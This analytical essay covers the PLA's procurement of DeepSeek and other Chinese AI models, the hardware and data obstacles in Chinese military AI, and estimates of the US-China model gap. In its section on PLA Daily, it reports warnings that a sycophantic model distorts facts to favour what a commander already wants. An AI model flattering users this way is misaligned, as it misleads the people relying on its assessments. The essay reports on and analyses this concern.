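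Norinco's vehicle attracted more attention. Reuters reported that the P60 could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, "powered by DeepSeek". Landship, which has worked on Norinco vehicles, aimed in its white paper to get DeepSeek's Janus-Pro to interpret one image per second on a Huawei driving computer. If Norinco's equipment is similar, DeepSeek cannot be steering the P60, because at that speed the vehicle would travel 14 metres between images. Ordinary self-driving software probably steers, while the language model turns an instruction into a route or a list of tasks. Landship's plans for the rest of 2025 were also all demonstrations, including off-road driving and a small drone that finds camouflaged targets.

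Researchers at Xi'an Technological University made the 48-second claim, and said a conventional planning team would need 48 hours for the same 10,000 scenarios. At that speed, their system would take less than five thousandths of a second per scenario. A reasoning model takes seconds or minutes per problem, so a conventional simulation must have done most of the scoring, unless the university had an enormous number of chips. The human comparison is also strange, because it has planners judging a new scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, when real staffs compare only a handful of plans.

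Some items in the coverage have no demonstrated link with DeepSeek. The PLA's tender for robot dogs that scout in packs dates from November 2024, two months before R1, and Reuters could not find out whether anyone fulfilled it. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* went beyond the evidence with its claim that China was "standardizing on DeepSeek across parts of the PLA". Its example was a different Norinco vehicle, the CS/VP16B, which Army Recognition itself chose to show what might carry such software.

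The tenders show a preference for DeepSeek. A dozen of those Reuters saw referred to DeepSeek, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau counted "dozens" of documents in six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small share of the PLA's AI purchases if demand was similar to that in 2023 and 2024, for which Probasco and colleagues collected 9,000 AI-related requests. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study.

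Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. Shanxi 100 Trust, one of the largest winners, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, all for AI hardware. So much of what observers call military adoption of DeepSeek is buying Chinese servers that can run it.

### Huawei chips and foreign parts

100 Trust's servers use Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and the company advertises its domestic components. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, but it found demand for Huawei chips in procurement notices and patents. Domestic hardware appeals to an army because a foreign supplier can stop deliveries, withhold updates or build in a weakness.

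Research laboratories were slower to switch to domestic chips. Over two years, academics at the National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100, compared with 15 AI patents that mentioned Ascend. As late as June 2025, the Rocket Force's engineering university described training a target-detection system on A100s. This is consistent with the tenders, because training a model usually takes more computing and better software than running one, and researchers tend to keep the equipment they know. The laboratories may also have bought the chips before the ban. Nvidia told Reuters that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military, but it had a reason to say so because it wanted to keep selling there.

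DeepSeek was less Chinese than its military admirers suggested. The company says it trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, and the House Select Committee on China says its service runs on advanced Nvidia chips that Washington restricts. The Jamestown Foundation points out that outsiders cannot check what hardware DeepSeek used because it has not published its training code. Two of the six small versions of R1, including the largest, are adaptations of Meta's Llama, so a PLA unit that installed one of these two to avoid foreign technology was still using an American model, with additional Chinese training.

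Software was another obstacle. Programmers everywhere write AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. Huawei offers an equivalent, CANN, but in December 2025 Wang Hsiu-wen wrote that outsiders still needed to test how far it lagged behind CUDA.

A year later, in December 2026, the state newspaper Economic Information Daily reported that Huawei's chips were handling heavy public traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model, and that China Telecom had trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend chips. It also described a test in which a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, running on a new Ascend chip, produced far more output than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 did on an Nvidia GB300, although the Ascend has only 13 per cent of the GB300's computing power. But the two chips ran different models, and MiniMax's may simply need less computing power. Experts in the same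 article conceded that individual Chinese chips were still weaker and in short supply, and that adapting to them might slow the development of new models and make training more expensive. These problems matter less to an army that mainly needs to run finished models on its own machines than to a company trying to overtake OpenAI.

### Whether the confidence lasted

PLA buyers kept asking for Chinese models in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement records in a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. In January the PLA sought servers for a command information system that would support development with both DeepSeek and Qwen. A document in May named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, which all had to work offline and help write software and build AI agents. On 2 July the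 PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to draft and check medical records, which supports the earlier reports about hospitals. In a notice on 10 July, the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network where personnel practise, and asked for help with "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek.

The committees chose these records to argue for restrictions on Chinese models, so the records are not a fair sample. Still, they suggest that DeepSeek had lost some of its special position while the preference for Chinese open-weight models remained. That preference is older than R1. In October 2024, the PLA had already asked for models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on an office network.

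There was less support for claims that China had caught up. DeepSeek itself ranked its V4 model behind the best models, and leading Chinese scientists were openly cautious about the gap in January 2026. AsiaOne reported that summer that some military researchers were still training their systems on American models' answers.

Recent articles in the army newspaper, PLA Daily, are about what AI does to an army, whoever built it. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called sycophancy a "severe threat" in June 2026. A sycophantic model distorts the facts to suit its user, so a commander who already wants to attack may get an assessment that favours attacking. A Chinese model can do this as easily as an American one. On 1 October the newspaper argued in *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms") that a technical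 advantage does not automatically become fighting ability, and that the technology of muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war on its own. A month later, *浅析AI赋能机理* said that AI was entering military affairs at tremendous speed and that studying how it helps in combat was essential to gaining an advantage.

PLA Daily was already printing similar warnings during the excitement of 2025. Morris and Gao report that in February of that year, weeks after R1's release, three authors argued there that new technology was not enough without people who could use it. One of them, Fan Jing of the AMS, acknowledged that China still had gaps in "key core technologies". The boldest claims for DeepSeek came from engineers, a contractor and the civilian press, so military opinion may have changed less than the coverage did.

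## What defence experts say holds the Chinese military back

Three American organisations have each read a large body of Chinese defence writing on AI. They found many weaknesses in the PLA, most of which would remain whichever AI model it used.

### What each survey read

*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which CSET published in June 2024, covers the years before large models spread. Its author, Sam Bresnick, searched a Chinese journal database for papers from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant papers and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12.

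Openly criticising the PLA can harm a Chinese author's career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author called for better sensors, Bresnick counted sensors as something the PLA needed to improve. This is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but it probably lengthens his list of weaknesses, because engineers also recommend improving things that already work. Authors who knew the most about secret programmes also faced the tightest limits on what they could write about them.

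Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (June 2025) has a narrower subject, the use in military intelligence of generative AI, which produces new text, images or video. Most of the report's material dates from 2023 onwards, and some comes from companies' publicity. The report has no fixed sample, so it can show that an idea exists in the PLA but not how common it is. Recorded Future did not check the technical claims, and it warns that people who develop or sell these tools have reason to exaggerate.

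The RAND survey of March 2026, by Wang and colleagues, covers January 2024 to July 2025, though a few of the papers it cites are older. The researchers started with a few journals and added others as they went, ending with 16. They also ran keyword searches of PLA Daily and state television. In total, they used more than 100 items, or five or six a month. They consider the journals representative because the research in them matches the PLA's stated aim of improving its kill chains. But several of the journals specialise in missiles, air defence or electronic warfare, so their research was likely to match that aim anyway.

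A fourth study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), covers 2023, the year after Bresnick's papers end. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, looked at all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published that year and found that 132 discussed military AI.

### Data, networks and testing

Most of the Chinese experts Bresnick read thought the United States was ahead in the military use of AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. An earlier CSET study had also found that Chinese experts rated American AI above their own. Several of the 2020–2022 papers supported this view with publicly reported American tests. This evidence is doubtful, because armed forces prefer to publicise successful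 tests.

Chinese defence experts had a stronger basis for their claims about their own side's data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data was kept on paper and seldom digitised, so other parts of the PLA could not train models on it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has few combat records. Exercises also produce data, but they are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Even combat data would be hard to use, because many training methods need correctly labelled examples. If a drone photographs something that looks like a tank but may be a decoy, nobody can label the picture with confidence.

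The data shortage persisted after large models arrived. In 2023, writers in PLA Daily pointed out that intercepted messages and reconnaissance reports come without labels and mix true information with enemy deception. The RAND survey found that researchers were short of underwater recordings and data on complex air combat. A model trained on most of the internet is little help with either, because few navies or air forces publish such material.

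Researchers have proposed simulating the missing data, adapting models from similar fields and hiring commercial data companies. In a 2024 patent application, a research institute of the arms maker Norinco proposed training a Chinese open-weight model, ChatGLM, on public sources, agents' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical data about weapons. This would ease the shortage of training text that the AMS intelligence team had complained about in 2023. It would also put many kinds of secret into one model, which could reveal them to anyone able to query it.

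Communications were another lasting worry. The 2020–2022 papers described links that could not carry enough drone video, jamming that cut drones off from their operators, and the near impossibility of long-range communication under water. Swarms make this harder because the drones must constantly exchange data with each other. In the journals that Wang and colleagues read, engineers were still working on bandwidth, delay and interference. The RAND team infers that the problem remains unsolved. That is probably right, although engineers in every country publish on these subjects.

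The defence experts whose work Bresnick reviewed also had doubts about standards and testing. One described development in "scattered and chaotic conditions", which makes it hard to connect systems from different builders. Others noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. A drone also has to pass tests on its own and then again as part of a swarm.

These problems made the technology hard to trust. The experts worried that people could not explain a neural network's answers, and that an enemy could make it misread a picture by changing a few details. Some feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians or hit friendly forces. Bresnick points out that these concerns contradict some American accounts of how China views military AI.

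### Invented facts and planted documents

Older recognition programs could mistake a bus for a tank. Generative AI introduced a new kind of error, because it can write a convincing report about a tank brigade that does not exist. The ChatBIT team thought this tendency to invent information made existing models unsuitable for direct use in intelligence.

The AMS team still suggested in 2023 that a model could introduce an analyst to an unfamiliar technical field, offer other explanations when the analyst had settled on one too early, and check finished conclusions for bias. They expected it to assist analysts rather than replace them, and advised introducing it gradually and evaluating the results.

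The same team feared that a rival would use generative AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese intelligence. In September 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that deepfakes made it much harder to use information from the internet. PLA Daily had warned in June 2020, before ChatGPT, that foreign agencies could use deepfakes against their rivals, but large models made this fear more pressing by making forgery easier.

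Checking one source against another helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose three websites report the same missile test, and each is wrong one time in five. If they gathered the news separately, all three will be wrong less than one time in a hundred, but if they copied the same document, all three will be wrong one time in five. A model that collects and summarises thousands of pages can easily treat copies of one document as independent reports.

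Chinese defence researchers have also considered this kind of deception from the attacker's side. In April 2024 the same Norinco institute applied for a patent on using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for cognitive warfare.

Ideology is another source of error. Researchers at a police university in Beijing warned in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. But Recorded Future cautions that a model trained to follow the party line, or trained on reports that already do, would produce less objective analysis and might encourage Chinese agencies to assume the worst about foreigners. Wang and colleagues found no article in their sample specifically about making military AI politically reliable, and suggest that the PLA may take that reliability for granted.

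Recorded Future outlines six possible results of the PLA's experiments, from large improvements to serious intelligence failures. In the worst case, the tools perform badly but the PLA believes they work well. Poor testing, an older complaint, would make that mistake more likely.

### The kill chain and the warehouse

Wang and colleagues found four ways Chinese researchers hope to strengthen kill chains. The first is to use AI at each step, for example to spot a small drone, track a ship or steer a missile. Researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University worked on predicting an approaching drone's purpose, so that defenders do not waste missiles on a decoy. The second is to combine reports from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace into one picture. The third is to have groups of drones divide tasks among themselves, and the fourth is to improve the communications that carry all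 this data.

In January 2025, two officers from an air defence brigade described in PLA Daily how this might work. Headquarters would publish a list of targets as they appeared, rather than deciding in advance which weapon attacks which target. Software would then compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do, and assign the strikes. The officers called this "order dispatch", and it resembles how a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

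The RAND team found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperating drones in PLA publications, and no evidence of systems in use. They also mention a state television report from January 2026, after their review period, in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. Swarms have therefore reached trials, but a televised trial does not show how they would cope with jamming.

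There is more evidence of actual use in logistics. Local units of the army, navy and air force report using AI to manage warehouses. Researchers also want to use it to predict how much fuel aircraft will need and when equipment will fail. A team at the logistics force's engineering university discussed humanoid robots that would carry supplies into dangerous areas and repair equipment, but conceded that power supply, movement control and unreliable AI were still obstacles. Chinese media report on AI in logistics in far more detail than on AI in weapons, so secrecy may explain some of the apparent lead of logistics over combat uses.

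Defence experts in the RAND survey also saw that AI would create new weak points. Two professors at the Army Engineering University worried about attacks on computing centres and power plants. Others feared backdoors in software, and "information cocoons" in which commanders see only the options a system selects for them. Scholars also warned that AI can make errors no human would, and that users may miss them because such errors are hard to imagine.

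### Old and new complaints

| Problem | Journals, 2020–2022 | Generative AI in intelligence, to mid-2025 | Kill chains and logistics, 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Little combat data, poor records | Little suitable text, secrecy | Too few real-world examples |
| Communications | Low bandwidth, jamming | Outside the subject | Low bandwidth, delay, interference |
| Standards and testing | Major concern | Calls to evaluate new tools | Mainly common rules for data |
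| Enemy deception | Decoys, tampered training data | Forged documents, deepfakes | Fake signals, maps and videos |
| Invented facts | Absent | Major concern | Present |
| Users' skills | Excluded from the study | Minor | Major concern |
| Risk of escalation | Common | Outside the subject | Rare |

Some differences between the table's columns come from the surveys' methods. Bresnick left workforce problems out of his study, so the later complaints about users' skills may not be new. Invented facts are a new problem, because the technology that produces them was hardly in use before 2023.

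The row on escalation is the most misleading. Most of the writers Bresnick cites thought AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races, while Wang and colleagues at RAND found little on escalation and suggested it might be a blind spot. But Bresnick searched for "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would naturally turn up articles raising such worries, and the RAND team read mainly engineering journals, where few people would discuss them.

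Takagi's sample did not depend on such search terms, and he found PLA Daily writers warning about unintended first strikes and battles that move too fast for political leaders to control. Rong and Hu raised similar fears in an article on AGI that the same newspaper published during RAND's review period. The blind spot is probably in the engineering literature more than in the PLA as a whole.

### A gap in models and a gap in use

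When people say that China is behind the United States in military AI, they may be comparing the two countries' models or how well their armed forces use them. Researchers measure the gap in ability between the best Chinese and American models with tests, and often express it in months. No standard test measures how well each military turns the models it has into results in the field.

Most of the complaints in the surveys are about obstacles to using AI. If a PLA unit replaced its model with the best American one, it would still have incomplete records, vulnerable radio links and officers who had not learned to work with AI.

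Suppose a unit takes 4 minutes to spot a target, 4 to identify it, 6 to send the data to headquarters and 6 to decide what to do, for a total of 20 minutes. A model that makes identification and decision ten times faster cuts those two steps from 10 minutes to 1, and the total to 11. Doubling the model's speed after that saves only another 30 seconds, while doubling the speed of the radio link saves 3 minutes.

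The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls the American lead in models "effectively meaningless" for military purposes. It puts the lead over open Chinese models at three to seven months, while armed forces take years to bring a system into service. The argument is good for weapons and command networks but too strong for tasks such as writing code or summarising documents, where a user can switch to a better model the day it comes out.

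Some obstacles affect both countries. The RAND team argues that AI in late 2025 was good at observing and classifying targets but lacked the reliable understanding of physics, causes and risks that complex tactical decisions require. Models have improved considerably since then, though the lack of combat data remains. Bresnick thought the American military appeared to face many of the same difficulties with trust, data and networks. A Chinese officer's complaint about data is therefore good evidence that the PLA has a problem, but not that the American military has solved its own.

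According to CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, it is impossible to know which country leads in military use of AI. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, similarly finds that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has built AI into its forces.

### Asking for money

Some complaints about weakness are also requests for money. In the clearest example from Bresnick's survey, the vice-chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, and that the state should fund companies working on the materials and chips that go into them. A senior political officer in the South Sea Fleet made a similar appeal in 2016, saying the navy would fall behind without the government's "determination and investment".

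That officer's remark comes from *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (Blasko 2019), which nevertheless takes PLA self-criticism seriously. Blasko, a former American army attaché in Beijing, says that units review each exercise and report their failings up the chain of command. Soldiers then study the criticisms in compulsory political sessions. Five standard slogans about the PLA's shortcomings appeared in more than 500 PLA Daily articles between 2006 and 2018. Blasko concludes that the criticism is meant for the army itself and is not a trick to deceive foreigners. Officers may still be lobbying for a bigger budget, even if their criticism is sincere. And because the slogans are repeated constantly, they are a poor guide to whether a problem is getting better or worse.

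The sensor executive's complaint should carry less weight because his own industry would be paid for the proposed remedy. The complaint about paper records is more credible because it embarrasses its authors' own service and the remedy is mostly better administration. Companies that sell finished AI tools have an incentive to play down the problems.

*Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals* (Blasko and Gunnell, 2025) recommends comparing the PLA's criticisms of itself with its actions. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in June 2025 it gave the force its own engineering university, which teaches subjects such as big data. Both steps suggest that the leadership also sees networks and technical skills as weaknesses, though neither shows how serious those weaknesses are.

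### AI as a shortcut

Other analysts think the PLA is too hopeful about AI. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, argues that PLA writing often treats AI as a shortcut around the lack of combat experience, and that enthusiasm for AI may hide deeper problems in training, campaign planning and cooperation between the services. Its main example, a PLA Daily article that recommended ChatGPT for basic tasks such as data analysis, is weak support for such a broad claim. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) likewise says that Beijing hopes to use predictive models and behavioural analysis to offset its inexperience.

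Takagi's survey contains better evidence, a 2023 PLA Daily article which argued that AI could learn to predict future wars without studying human experience of war. The article cited AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that mastered Go by playing against itself. But the rules of Go determine who wins each game, while the result of a simulated war depends on its designers' assumptions about weapons, weather and morale. An army that has not fought for decades has little to check those assumptions against. Some of the experts Bresnick cites had similarly doubted that data from training would prepare AI for real battles.

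Takagi found that the newspaper's writers knew most of AI's limits. They thought it a mistake to judge AI by its present faults because they were counting on larger models to suddenly acquire new abilities and change the form of war. Takagi compares them with 1920s theorists who wrongly thought bombers alone could win wars. He also points out that Germany developed the ideas behind blitzkrieg in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive.

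Many PLA authors reject the idea that AI can make up for weak commanders. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that success depends on the quality of the people using AI, because a model cannot take responsibility for its recommendations. The PLA uses a slogan from 2015, the "five incapables", to describe officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected.

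The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Georgetown researchers warn the PLA may be tempted to use AI as a substitute for such officers. An officer who cannot judge a situation has the most to gain from a machine's advice, but he is also the least likely to notice when that advice is wrong or merely agrees with him. Chinese researchers have proposed standard AI courses and a library of practice cases. One team suggested sending military personnel to work temporarily on major national construction projects that use AI, where they would learn to work with the systems but would not face an enemy trying to deceive them.

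## Scientists on the gap with the United States

Defence writers complained mostly about obstacles to using AI, but the civilian scientists who build China's large models have worried more about how far those models trail American ones. Several said so on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Tsinghua University held with the AI company Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the published transcript.

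Four speakers discussed the gap on a panel. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, founded Zhipu and is its chief scientist. Lin Junyang led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, Yao Shunyu had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, and Yang Qiang teaches at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gave it reason to sound confident. But the moderator, Li Guangmi, ended the panel by appealing for more money and chips for Chinese AI, and an industry that wants more support has some reason to stress how far behind it is.

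### The odds of a Chinese leader

Li asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin joked that this was a dangerous question and gave a number only when pressed. He said 20 per cent, and called even that very optimistic. Sources differ slightly on the figure, but this hardly matters because Lin was guessing. Two translations, ChinaTalk's and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), give 20 per cent. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives less than 20 per cent, and John Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent".

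His main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China. He also said that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge share of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his side used most of its compute to serve existing customers. He saw some advantage in scarcity, because it forces engineers to fit models and hardware closely together, but he had already missed one chance to do that. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers, who needed three years to bring out a chip, asked him whether large models would still use the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, when the chip came out. He didn't dare commit himself, but large models did still use it three years later.

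Tang warned that the gap "might still be widening", although Chinese companies had published impressive open-weight models and some people thought China had overtaken America. Tang pointed out that most American models are closed. This is a good reason to think the gap may be larger than it looks, since outsiders can't examine what American laboratories are holding back, but it doesn't explain why the gap would be growing. In Geopolitechs' summary, Tang warned only that the gap may not have narrowed.

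He also gave an example of how test scores can overstate a model's ability. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 did well on reasoning and coding tests in July 2025, but users found that it couldn't produce a working copy of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request. Zhipu then trained the model further in realistic programming environments.

Yao was the most optimistic and called the probability "quite high". He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. He said this would require China to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and to have business customers willing to pay for AI and more researchers willing to take risks. He said Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable. When Li asked which company would most likely lead the next big change in method, Yao named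 OpenAI.

So Yao and Lin disagree less than their odds suggest, since both expected Chinese companies to follow closely and both doubted that China yet had what it takes to go first. The comparison with electric cars also fits poorly with Yao's view that business customers would pay extra for the strongest model, because a carmaker can win with a cheaper version of a known product. If one model completes eight or nine tasks out of ten and another completes five or six, the user of the weaker model has to check everything because he doesn't know which answers are wrong.

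The academician Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, gave the closing address. In ChinaTalk's translation, he focused on machines that act for themselves and did not discuss the gap with the United States. He thought it would be technically very hard to make a machine that can bear responsibility, and he questioned whether machines should be aligned with humans, who he said are greedy and deceptive. He also said that he used to oppose his students starting companies, but large language models had changed his mind and he now thinks the best of them should.

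### Why fewer chips slow research most

Lin's point about serving customers implies that the gap in chips available for research is wider than the gap in total chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese company has 10,000, a tenfold gap at the low end of Lin's range. If each needs 8,000 chips to serve its customers, the American company has 92,000 left for research and the Chinese company has 2,000, a 46-fold gap.

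Suppose that testing a new idea properly takes 2,000 chips and one month, and that one idea in a hundred leads to an important advance. The Chinese company can test 12 ideas a year, which gives it an 11 per cent chance of at least one advance (1 − 0.99¹²). The American company can test 552 and is almost certain to find one.

Running a finished model is much less demanding. If one copy needs eight chips, a hospital or a headquarters with eight chips gets the same answers whether its country has ten thousand chips or ten million. A national shortage limits how many people can use the model at once, but not the quality of its answers. This is less true of AI agents that work for hours on one task, since they use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question.

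The example also shows why Chinese engineers care so much about efficiency. If the Chinese company can serve its customers with 4,000 chips, it triples its research chips from 2,000 to 6,000. The same saving would increase the American company's research chips by only 4 per cent.

The shortage matters somewhat less in practice because researchers try ideas on small models first. Lin said his team had tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion. A Chinese company also doesn't need to repeat 552 experiments if it can learn which one worked. Yao was confident that Chinese teams could master a proven method within months. China could therefore stay close behind the United States for years and still seldom be first.

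Tang wanted to judge AI by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of investment. He said developers had gone from 10 to 30 terabytes of training data and could go to 100, but might spend one or two billion for very little return. He still planned to make models bigger and train them on more data. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the analyst Kendra Schaefer writes that American chip controls are also pushing Beijing to get more out of the hardware China already has, through national planning, local oversight and wider use of cloud services.

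### Doubts about large language models

Some Chinese scientists think the Americans are using their chips on the wrong approach to AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET study by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), collects statements from leading researchers who doubt that language models alone will lead to general intelligence.

Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and is known abroad as Song-Chun Zhu, is the bluntest of these scientists. He compares China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the real goal is to reach the Moon. He thinks making the models bigger cannot produce general intelligence, because they lack a cognitive architecture and can't reason about causes or mathematics. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that language models need too much data and computing, lose old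 skills when trained on new ones, and don't detect their own errors.

Others see language models as one part of a larger system. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, would combine them with explicit knowledge and the laws of physics. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects further gains from scale but also wants machines that learn by acting in the world and machines modelled on the brain. Tang Jie also belongs in this group, as he has argued that human-level AI must be "embodied", meaning it has a real or simulated body to explore its surroundings.

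The alternatives differ considerably. Zhu wants a machine that sets its own tasks and is driven by values instead of data. Its own basic values, along with social ones, would guide what it chooses to learn. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025) reports that he has also called for research on "small data", or learning from few examples. A child can recognise a new animal after seeing a few pictures, while a language model trains on trillions of words. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons, like nerve cells, send brief pulses whose timing carries information. Neurons in an ordinary network pass on numbers instead.

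Hannas and colleagues also looked for these doubts in research papers. They found 78 documents on general AI and language models, rejected 15 as off topic, and picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese work on the models' weaknesses. The sample is weaker evidence of doubt than they suggest, because a scientist who tries to fix a fault in language models may well believe in them. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, both helped write one of the 24 papers, on controlling what a model writes. Their companies are among those that have pushed language models furthest in China.

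Hannas and colleagues think Beijing's support for several approaches may give China an advantage, and they compare that support to the state's early investment in solar panels. But solar panels already worked when China began making them on a huge scale. Spiking networks and value-driven machines are closer to the unproven research that Yao said his colleagues avoid.

The scepticism has continued. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, who complained that people exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much. Caixin's May commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) said that brute-force AI was "hitting a wall" and that China was preparing for what would come after language models. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that several executives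 at AGI-Next made the narrower argument that chatbots were reaching their limits and developers should turn to agents.

The results of 2026 have gone against the idea of a wall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could complete about half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person around 12 hours. Zhu's complaint about mathematics is out of date, since language models now do original work in the subject. Their spatial understanding has also improved. Lin said in January that models could see very fine detail in a picture but fail to tell left from right. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best score on a test about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. The test used only 60 photographs, and passing it is much easier than assembling the furniture.

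China's progress came mostly from language models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who follows open models, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 an example of a Chinese laboratory "executing on scaling the known areas". No model built on Zhu's or Zeng's principles has come near the top of the general rankings.

The milder criticisms have held up better. Developers now improve language models by having them write and run programs and learn from the results, which is a limited form of the learning by action that Huang and Tang wanted. Models still learn little from their daily work, and Tang named memory and continual learning among his priorities for 2026. Predictions in early 2025 that language models would soon stop improving were wrong, but it is still unsettled whether they can reach general intelligence.

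### Three per cent, three months or seven

Estimates of the gap vary widely. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent, a record low, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American financial company. A week later Epoch AI, an American research group, reported that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December the American AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days.

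| What was compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, overall score (Stanford) | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Best Chinese and American models, overall score (Bloomberg) | October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open and closed models, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

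The first difference is in the units. Raschka used a general index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, which put the Chinese model 8 per cent behind. He also measured the lag in days, using the first public closed model to reach 337. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier. Both figures describe how far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro was on the same day.

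A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. If the index began at 200 instead of zero, the scores would be 137 and 168, and the same 31-point gap would be 18 per cent. China Daily does not explain how Bloomberg calculated its 3 per cent, so nobody can convert it into months.

The choice of test matters at least as much. In June Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on a test of long programming tasks, against 75.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a harder programming test it scored 13 against 26, according to the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, which reported both results in *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？”* (2026). Easy tests make models look alike because all the good ones do well. Hacking is more like a hard test because it takes long chains of reasoning and skilled use of software tools. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models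 were still weak in both areas.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Developers can also prepare their models for a public test, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with ones whose questions are secret, and concludes that the public tests understate the lag of open models by almost half. It adds that the secret tests may overstate the lag, because testers often have to rent open models from outside companies that sometimes run them badly.

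Timing is another reason the figures differ. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. A count made just after a Chinese release therefore shows a smaller lag than one made just before. Epoch AI's average lag of four months on its general index avoids this problem because it covers several releases.

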